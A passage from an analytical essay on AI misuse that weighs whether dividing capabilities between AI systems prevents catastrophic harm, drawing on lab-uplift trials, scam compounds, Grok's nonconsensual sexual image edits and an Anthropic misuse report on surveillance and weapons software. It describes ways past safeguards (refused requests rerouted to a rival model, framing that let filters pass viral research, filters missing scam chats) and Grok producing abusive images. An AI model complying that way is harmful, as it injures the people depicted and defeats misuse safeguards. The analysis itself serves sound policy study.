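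Multiplying the separate success rates for the three tasks would have underestimated how many novices could do all three, by a factor of nearly three for people with AI and more than five for people without. It would also have suggested that AI makes completion about 1.6 times as likely, although slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. With so few successes, neither that ratio nor the observed difference is reliable. Multiplying success rates caused the same problem in the earlier example of mixed attackers.

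The trial supports the idea that the tasks require different capabilities. About 62 percent of all participants completed cell culture, but only 6 percent completed all three core tasks. The trial cannot show whether separating those capabilities between AI systems would help, because everyone in the AI group had general-purpose models for every task. A direct test would need a third group whose models could each help with only one task.

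### A second look at the failures

DNA assembly had the lowest success rate of the core tasks in the AI group, and it was the only one of the five tasks at which that group did worse than the control group. Participants first planned the assembly at a computer, choosing the right parts from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them, and then did the rest of the work at the bench.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. (This is Christopher Rodriguez, not the Rodriguez of the Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks.) The paper starts from the 60 people in the AI group who got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly all the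 failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

However, many of the 56 had requested more parts than they needed and then used the wrong ones. The researchers checked what each person had used in the last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong parts and another four had the right parts but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent of that group and 21 percent of all 56.

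Of the 48 people who reached the task and failed, 31 therefore had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were at the bench. Much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was a planning failure, and the mistake often came from the AI. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials for this task. It is unclear how many of the 31 would have succeeded with better advice, because some may have misread or ignored good advice and others might have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, and they present 41 percent as an upper bound on the success rate at the bench.

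If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That would be 32 percent instead of 16, well above the internet group's 18 percent. But these counts cover only the AI group, and people in the internet group may have made similar planning mistakes.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they cope better with badly written questions. A trial with current models might therefore find more uplift. Hands-on work is still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. But the 2025 result was partly due to model errors that developers have since corrected, so it doesn't prove that AI cannot help a novice succeed in the laboratory.

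### Knowledge without a laboratory

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for some of them. The models were from about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

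Novices' scores were low even with AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, gives accuracy rates of about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Those rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, so the 4.16 multiple presumably reflects a statistical adjustment or a ratio of odds. According to the same post, the task most directly related to misuse gave the noisiest results.

Low scores mean little on their own, because experts also found the questions difficult. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. This does not show that the novices were as capable as the experts, who were working under different conditions than usual. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or consult colleagues.

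In many cases, the AI models did better alone than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could, or were overruling correct answers. Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial, where 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be an easy way to ask what has gone wrong. Uplift could therefore increase as people learn to use AI better, even if the models did not improve.

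The gap between a fourfold improvement on a computer and a 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory suggests that high scores on written tests are a poor guide to what a novice can do at the bench. The gap can't be treated as a measure of tacit knowledge, because the two studies set different tasks and the reanalysis of DNA assembly shows that bad planning caused part of the laboratory shortfall.

### What forecasters made of the result

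The Active Site result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

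A fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would thus come with only a twofold increase in risk. The forecasters may have thought that most of the risk comes from people who are not novices, or that obstacles outside the laboratory would still stop most attempts. Both beliefs are compatible with an attack requiring several capabilities at once. If the first is right, though, keeping those capabilities separate would offer less protection, because people with more skills of their own need fewer from AI.

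The trial would be hard to repeat often. A member of the trial team writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that it cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The team member recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether cheaper written tests still measure the right thing, but warns that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in real conditions.

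### Help for people who already have the skills

Many critics of these trials think that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist has laboratory skills that a novice might take years to acquire, and may also have a laboratory and a legitimate reason to buy materials. The biologist might lack only a single piece of specialist knowledge, in which case the separation between capabilities would not help prevent an attack. A little help to the right expert might therefore matter more than a lot of help to a hundred novices.

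On the other hand, help to experts may matter less than help to novices, because there are far fewer experts, very few of them want to hurt anyone, and they have less to learn about a subject they already know well. Which kind of help matters more depends on whether models can supply knowledge that experts lack or do an expert's work much faster.

Tests of planning suggest that AI helps experts somewhat. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on biological threat scenarios, with or without GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic found a larger effect when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet,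 although none of their plans was fully workable.

These tests cover only the planning stage. In its essay, METR calls for laboratory trials with expert teams but explains that these would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, novel research has no agreed measure of success, and the work needs closer supervision because it could be dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that AI can improve bench work directly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This is a single result from a company with an interest in showing that its models are useful to science. It is still notable because improving a procedure is among the skills that Jia and colleagues expect to take a person months or years to learn. Tacit knowledge offers less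 protection if an AI can make such improvements by reasoning and experiment.

OpenAI has also begun to test how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on evidence that scientists see every day, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Recognising why an experiment has failed is one of the main things a novice would otherwise need a mentor for. The test measures agents working alone, so it does not show how much they would help a person.

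### Five cases of working scientists

Some evidence about experts comes from real use. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, also the source of the espionage and data theft cases described earlier, describes five cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support a biological weapons programme. Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The same work could have helped develop vaccines or medicines.

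Two of the cases concern research that might make a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the investigation led to a service that gave dozens of life scientists unauthorised access to several companies' models. Requests that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. The filters confined this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical.

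In the third case, a scientist had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on viruses, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two cases involved using computers to study or redesign toxins, and the filters also let most of that work through. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these users were professionals working on new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons.

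None of the scientists needed AI to supply every capability. They had training, colleagues and in some cases apparent access to the biological materials, and they wanted help with reading, planning, analysis and writing. If one of them had meant harm, a model that could help only with those tasks would have supplied what was missing. But the cases do not show that this help was essential, because the scientists might well have done the same work more slowly without AI. Saving someone a week on a grant application is also very different from making a weapon possible.

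Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's reading of these cases without knowing who was involved. The company also reports a broader search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

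Tests of Anthropic's 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, clearly showed that they were well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. For current models, Anthropic says that the evidence is no longer certain and that it "cannot make that same assurance". This does not establish that the models give such help, but it means that Anthropic can no longer argue that they are safe in the hands of experts because they lack the capability.

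Anthropic has responded by adding stronger filters to its recent models, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to users it has vetted. Keeping these capabilities from dangerous users this way depends on telling them from trustworthy scientists. That would have been difficult in these five cases, and impossible with a Biopreparat researcher who did not know what the work was for.

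## Fraud: which steps AI takes over

In fraud, someone with legitimate access to the money sends it to the criminal, so the criminal needs no laboratory and often no break-in. The criminal's main task is to persuade that person, and much of the persuading is writing and talking, which language models do well.

Most frauds have five steps. The fraudster finds a victim, makes contact, gains the victim's trust, gets paid, and moves the money out of reach. The victim loses the money when they pay, but the loss may not be final until the fraudster moves it, because a bank that acts quickly can sometimes return it.

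### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to police, the fraudsters had used public video and audio of the real people to fake everyone on the call except the employee. The employee sent them 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about 25.6 million US dollars) in 15 transfers, which Dezeen reported went to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had put aside some initial suspicions and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company.

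AI mattered at the trust step, because the familiar faces overcame the employee's doubts. The other steps seem to have depended much less on it. The fraudsters had to know whom to approach, have bank accounts ready, and deceive an employee who could send the whole sum alone. In ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, an Arup spokeswoman said the firm's internal systems were not compromised, so the fraudsters probably could not have made the transfers themselves. She declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether the employee followed the firm's payment procedure. Either way, a second person who checked with headquarters before approving the payments would probably have stopped them.

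The faked call resembles the short circuit in Mackie's house fire, because fraudsters often get companies to pay without faking a call. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, puts losses from business email compromise at 3.05 billion dollars. In this type of fraud, criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 30 million dollars of those losses, or 1 percent.

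### Inside the scam compounds

Gaining the victim's trust took a single video call at Arup, but it takes weeks in romance-baiting, which leaves far more work for AI to do. The fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who does this work. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

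In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made contact with victims and built trust. The remaining 13 percent managed the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. The exact split may differ elsewhere, but insiders consistently said that low-level workers won victims' trust and then handed the victims over to senior staff.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used a commercial chatbot every day. They are not a random sample, because the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, but their unanimous answer suggests that the practice was common. The table shows how the operations divided the work.

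| Step | What AI does | What the gangs buy | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and contacting victims | Writes varied greetings, in a minority of operations | Identity documents for online profiles, at 70 to 100 dollars | Send messages and screen out people with little money |
| Gaining trust | Translates, polishes and drafts replies; alters faces in short video calls | | Choose and send the replies |
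| Getting paid | | Copies of investment websites, at a little over 200 dollars | Senior staff persuade the victim to invest |
| Moving the money | | | Managers and launderers pass it through chains of transactions |

None of the insiders described AI running the trust stage from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That obstacle would disappear if models became cheap enough. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of the payment stage for longer, because it requires improvisation and one mistake can waste weeks of work.

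If AI did all the work of the 87 percent for free, the remaining 13 percent, the senior staff, would limit how many victims the division could defraud. A syndicate that kept its headcount at 300 and filled every post with senior staff could handle almost eight times as many victims, but only if it could find that many skilled people and enough ways to receive the money. A syndicate that kept only its existing senior staff would gain much less. It would save on wages and could choose its victims more carefully, and its managers would have fewer workers to supervise.

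### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues also ran a blinded trial to test whether AI could handle the trust stage alone. For seven days, 22 volunteers each texted two partners, believing both were human. One was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now well behind the best models. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

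The AI agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18 percent for the human partners. Volunteers also gave the AI agent a higher overall trust score (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages.

The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks. With 22 volunteers, the percentages correspond to about ten people and four. If the two figures came from separate groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Each volunteer had both partners, so the exact probability depends on how many people complied with both. The AI agent also recommended a productivity app while the person recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found one more appealing.

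The trial is poor evidence that AI is better than a professional scammer, because the human partners had six hours of training and real scammers may have months of practice. It is better evidence that an AI agent can keep up a human persona for a week and then get a fair number of people to do as it asks.

A real scam asks for money and often lasts much longer than this trial did. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial could not measure how many people would ignore a stranger's first message. Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers, who came mostly from a university community, were probably harder to deceive than typical victims. But people who join a university study may be less suspicious of the strangers they meet in it.

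After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. The signs may also have been noticeable to anyone looking for them, in which case a warning beforehand might have protected some volunteers.

### A dating network with several AI models

By 2026, at least one operation had automated most of its conversations. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time.

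The app showed users about three AI personas for every real person. The real people were gig workers who made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the service was genuine. A small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers to send, and a third model produced profile pictures.

This business had little need for the senior persuaders that the compounds rely on, because users paid through many in-app purchases to keep messaging. A fraud that collects money this way may earn less from each victim than one that takes someone's savings, but it avoids one of the steps that seemed hardest to automate.

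Criminals can also sell AI services to each other. Anthropic mentions a 2025 case in which someone ran a service that generated dating-app messages for other scammers. In another case, a member of the data theft network described earlier used AI to develop an online shop for stolen payment-card details.

### Where the money can stop

The last step depends on banks and other payment companies, and it often fails. In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving 1.16 billion dollars in attempted theft, and the banks froze 58 percent of the money. Victims presumably reported these cases quickly, so the rate for all frauds must be much lower. Losses involving cryptocurrency came to 11.4 billion dollars, more than half of all losses reported to the centre that year. A victim can send cryptocurrency without going through a bank that could freeze the payment.

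One bank account in the FBI report received money from two unrelated victims. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to it after receiving false instructions. The bank froze the account. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send a million dollars on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the office's bank recalled the payment because of the earlier freeze. The fraudsters used the account twice, which suggests that accounts able to receive such sums are hard to obtain, though this is only one case.

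### What the loss figures reveal about AI

Americans and others reported losses of 20.9 billion dollars to the centre in 2025, up 26 percent on 2024. Online fraud made up 17.7 billion of this. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of 893 million dollars, about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for 632 million of the 893 million.

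Other estimates of the total vary widely. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates of over $500 billion a year, although these figures may not cover the same countries or crimes.

The 4 percent figure depends on what victims noticed. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being defrauded, let alone whether AI was involved. The gap between 632 million dollars and the 8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall could exist because many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved, as the FBI argues, or because fraudsters rarely use AI. The interviews with insiders are better evidence that victims overlook AI's involvement.

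The label could also overstate AI's importance. It covers complaints that report "AI-related information", so it may include frauds that would have worked just as well without AI. The share of conversations in which a syndicate uses AI also doesn't determine how much more it steals. Measuring AI's contribution requires an estimate of what fraudsters would have stolen without it, which a count of complaints cannot provide.

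A larger estimate does not solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost 148.2 billion dollars in 2025, including 6.3 billion to AI-enabled scams and crimes, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor. If so, its AI share of about 4 percent comes from the FBI's data.

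The trend over time is hardly more informative. Reported losses rose by 49 percent in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and by 21, 33 and 26 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from more complaints, while the average loss rose by about 7 percent. Complaints would be expected to rise if AI let fraudsters contact more people, but also if more victims decided to report.

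### Losses that are catastrophic only in total

None of these frauds comes close to SB 53's threshold of a billion dollars from a single incident. The Arup loss would have to be 39 times as large. Even a whole criminal call-centre network in India, which the FBI says deceived more than 600 Americans, caused reported losses of 48.7 million dollars, about a twentieth of the threshold.

Gressel and colleagues cite a figure of more than 75 billion dollars in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts over four years, and they identified over 500 suspected compounds. That averages roughly 38 million dollars per compound per year. The average is very crude, since some of the money came from elsewhere and the largest compounds must take much more. A big syndicate might therefore reach a billion dollars over several years. Its scams might have counted under the broader wording of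 SB 53's earlier draft, but they would be hard to call a single incident.

There is a reasonable case for treating a sudden loss differently from many small ones, because a billion-dollar loss in one day can overwhelm the people who have to respond, whereas banks and police can learn from earlier frauds before later ones happen. But individual victims may never recover. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over reported losing more than 100,000 dollars each, and the FBI referred 38 investment fraud victims for suicide intervention after contacting them.

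It therefore seems fair to call the total catastrophic for society, but it doesn't test the single-incident form of premise 1, because it comes from thousands of fraudsters who each complete a separate pathway. If the total does count, the relevant amount is what AI adds to it. A 6 percent increase in the online fraud reported to the FBI would add more than a billion dollars a year in losses. An AI that only made trust-building easier might cause an increase of that size, and by this measure one capability would be enough for a catastrophe.

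### Whether separating AI systems would interrupt a fraud

A single fraud needs all or nearly all of its steps, and different people often carry them out. Architectural separation is less promising than this suggests, because the syndicates had every capability they needed before they began using AI. Their gap, as the general condition defines it, is empty. AI makes one part of the work cheaper or better, and a narrow model that could only hold friendly conversations in several languages would provide most of that benefit.

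Developers can hardly withhold that ability, since it is much of what ordinary users want, and its misuse is hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations that stopped before the request for money. The filters identified none as scams, although one caught nearly all of a set of tax scams.

The dating network had already divided its work between models from different companies. This did not stop the fraud, because the studio combined the models' work itself. It may have made detection harder, since each company could see only part of the operation. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any single conversation. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other companies.

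Separating these capabilities could do more against a beginner who has no staff, no bank accounts and nobody to launder money. An AI agent that could find victims, talk to them, take payment and move the proceeds would replace most of a syndicate. If the agent had no access to payment systems, the beginner would still need accomplices, who might refuse, cheat or go to the police. The protection depends on how easily the beginner can buy the missing services from other criminals, and on banks, which can refuse an account or freeze a payment whichever AI wrote the messages.

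## Harms that need only one capability from an AI

Some people lack only one of the capabilities they need to cause a harm, whereas the scam syndicates had all of them before they used AI. When the gap (what the user can get only from an AI) is that one capability, the harm is a single-capability harm, as described in premise 1.

Two sorts of harm fit this definition. In an output harm, the model's output is itself the harm, and the user supplies only what nearly everyone has, such as a photograph and a sentence of instructions. In a completion harm, the model produces something harmless on its own, often ordinary software or a sorted list, which becomes dangerous when combined with the user's other resources.

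Dividing capabilities between AI systems prevents neither kind of harm, because one of the systems still has the capability the user needs. In a completion harm, the user already has the other capabilities, so the developer cannot keep them separate from the one the AI supplies.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the same idea as a ladder leading up to a gate. A state, a criminal group or an expert already has some of the rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how bad it is.

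### Grok's image tool

On 23 and 24 December 2025, the social network X introduced a button for editing images with Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, especially women and children, without their consent.

The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (11 June 2026). It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million over about the same period. The Commissioner takes no position on the number. X had removed 126 posts by March in response to reports from Canadian users, and xAI could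 not reliably count the images made in its separate Grok app.

Grok had been able to edit photographs on request since about April 2025, and an upgrade in July made the faces in edited images closer to the originals. The button made editing more convenient but did not give Grok a new skill. The number of victims of an output harm can therefore jump without any improvement in the model.

Separating image-making from posting would probably have slowed the spread of Grok's images. Grok could do both because its account on X replied in public, whereas images from the separate app stayed private unless the user shared them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose mainly from the public account. But users can also post the images themselves, and an image harms the person in it even if only a few people see it.

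A developer could also offer one system that edits photographs of real people and another that makes sexual pictures of imaginary ones. The protection would come from the photo editor's refusal to make sexual images, whether or not the other system existed. The Commissioner similarly concluded that, with strong safeguards from the start, the companies could probably have prevented the harmful images and still offered image editing at a comparable cost.

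The Commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they had no valid consent from the people depicted and because a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies disagreed, arguing that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, since the user chooses the photograph and writes the request. The Commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. The companies began investigating on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. X later said that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the original total. In June the Commissioner still did not consider the matter resolved.

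Other regulators have been slower. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the case as still under investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* also reports problems with children's access to pornography on X, but describes them as not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), which was still undecided on 3 December. On that date, Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One of those reports had rated the spread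 of child abuse material as a low risk.

The problem extends well beyond Grok. According to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and works to remove them, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 2.8 times the previous year's rate, though part of the increase may come from more intensive searching. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which the analysts recorded age and gender.

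These harms are grave, but they fall below the catastrophic threshold used here, which counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. The Canadian report lists damage to reputation, blackmail, bullying, grooming and lost employment. Even if a court counted severe psychological harm as serious injury, it would still have to decide whether millions of requests by separate users were one incident.

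### Surveillance and weapons software

Completion harms are harder to recognise because the AI's part in them looks like normal office work. Anthropic describes several in its September 2026 misuse report. The table separates what the users already had from what they got from AI. Some entries in the second column are inferred from what the users were building.

| Case | What the user already had | What the AI supplied | Outcome |
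|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Access to phone networks and state registers, and the power to detain people | Software engineering | Deployed |
| Monitoring of political speech for Chinese officials | Government clients and a list of groups to watch | Reading, scoring and summarising | Regular briefings |
| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A surveillance business, probably with customers in the Gulf | Sorting people by location, social group and political leaning | Banned at the pilot stage |
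| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Rocket hardware, expertise and the means to test it | Software engineering | One field test, which appears to have failed |

In Mali, a single person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Intelligence service staff can request a dossier on any phone number without showing that they have legal authority, although Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. Anthropic banned the person's account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with other AI models.

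Claude helped build the platform, but other models, run locally, write the dossiers. If the dossiers are essential, the intelligence service needed two capabilities from AI, so this is not strictly a single-capability harm. The case would still weaken the argument for separation, because the user combined two separate AI systems. If the service mainly wanted the calls and messages, it needed only engineering from AI.

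The Chinese monitoring operation had Claude score news and social media posts by political sensitivity and turn them into government briefings, some of which recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic thinks, with medium confidence, that a contractor ran the operation. The company that profiled users in Iran and the Gulf fed Claude about 25 posts at a time and got back an estimate of each person's politics with a confidence rating. Anthropic found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its surveillance product against real targets. A list of people who seem to oppose a government can lead to arrests if a police force has it, but does little if a student of politics has it.

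The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a different job. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already built simulation software that it can use without Claude.

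It is unclear why the test failed. Either the software was at fault, in which case the AI had not reliably supplied the capability, or the cell also lacked something else. In both cases the cell was missing a capability it needed, so this was only an attempted completion harm. What the users themselves contributed was not unusual. Anthropic reports four cases of weapons development, in China, Russia and Yemen, and says that the people involved had hardware and relevant expertise in all of them.

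Developers find it harder to refuse requests for surveillance software than requests for abusive images, which can be recognisable whoever asks for them. A program that searches a database looks much the same whether a shop or a secret police force will use it. When two Iranian units asked Claude to profile people and write propaganda, it refused the explicit requests, but many of their requests for surveillance software got through.

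### Whether surveillance or weapons could reach the threshold

Monitoring phones can help a state find people, but to cause a catastrophe the state would also have to seize them and hurt or kill them. A state with police and prisons may need help only with finding them. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures by Mali's security services, but Anthropic does not connect any of them to the platform.

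More than 50 people would also have to die or suffer serious injury in one incident, as could happen if soldiers attacked a meeting that the software had located. But a government using such a system for repression would more likely arrest people one at a time over several years. The single-incident rule would then exclude these harms, as it excludes most fraud.

Conventional weapons can meet the single-incident rule without this difficulty. In April 2022, a missile strike on the railway station in Kramatorsk, Ukraine, killed about 60 people. If a group had a comparable missile and a launch crew, and lacked only working guidance software, an AI that supplied the software could turn a harmless failure into a catastrophe. This hypothetical case is probably the most credible counterexample to premise 1 considered here. The AI's share of responsibility for the harm would depend on the target,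 because a crowded city is easy to hit without good guidance, while a distant or small target is not.

SB 53 would probably not count such an attack as a catastrophic risk from AI, even if it killed enough people to meet the law's casualty threshold. The model's conduct must also be on the law's list. The item on expert help with weapons does not cover ordinary missiles, and a model writing software for an attentive engineer does not meet the others.

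Nuclear weapons could cause much greater harm, but fewer users lack only one of the capabilities needed to build them. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or a civilian nuclear programme. AI cannot supply the nuclear material or the specialised facilities. Even if a state has both, the expertise it lacks might involve many capabilities rather than one, and it can also train its own experts if it is prepared to wait.

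### How persuasive AI has been in experiments

Mass persuasion is the hardest candidate to assess, because AI is clearly good at part of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when instructed well. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, apparently because the models persuaded people by making many factual claims.

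Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. Before the 2024 American presidential election, likely Trump voters who talked with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but about four times as large as earlier studies had found for television-style adverts. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters shifted by around ten points.

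False claims can persuade people too. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose about as much as it fell when the model argued against it. A second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the increase.

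All these participants had agreed to take part and pay attention, which most people don't do for a stranger's political message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* by including the cost of reaching people. They estimated that a chatbot would cost 48 to 74 dollars for each voter persuaded, compared with about 100 dollars for an ordinary campaign. Persuading 100,000 voters would cost 4.8 to 7.4 million dollars instead of about 10 million, a useful saving for a campaign that could already afford the 10 million. However, they found that ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to expand.

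CSIS makes the same point about propaganda, saying that AI can write any amount of it but can't supply an audience. Recent influence operations fit this. Anthropic rates them on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels based on how far an operation spreads. A Kenyan campaign that ordered posts in batches of 50 was rated one, and Anthropic found no real people it had reached. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand fake accounts and was rated two. An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used about 300 fake influencers and was rated three. Several of these groups had to invent an audience because they lacked a real one.

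Persuasion is closer to a single-capability harm for anyone who already has an audience, such as a state broadcaster or a company with a popular chatbot. Staff and contractors for Russian state media used Claude to write and edit material that the outlets released through their normal channels, including at least one live broadcast. But broadcasters already employ writers, and the one post whose audience Anthropic could measure had about 2,000 views.

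Persuasion can contribute to deaths on a catastrophic scale when violent people are listening. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that one radio station was responsible for about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, although the political scientist Scott Straus had earlier judged the effect of radio to be marginal. The station used human presenters, and militias were ready to act. The AI experiments measured only changes in opinion, and a change of four or even ten points on a scale is weak evidence that someone would commit violence.

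### Whether the users could have hired people

A sceptic can reply that most of these users could have hired someone instead. States ran surveillance programmes long before AI, and East Germany's Ministry for State Security had around 90,000 full-time employees by 1989. On this view, AI gave these users little uplift, because it made these harms cheaper and faster to carry out but made no new ones possible.

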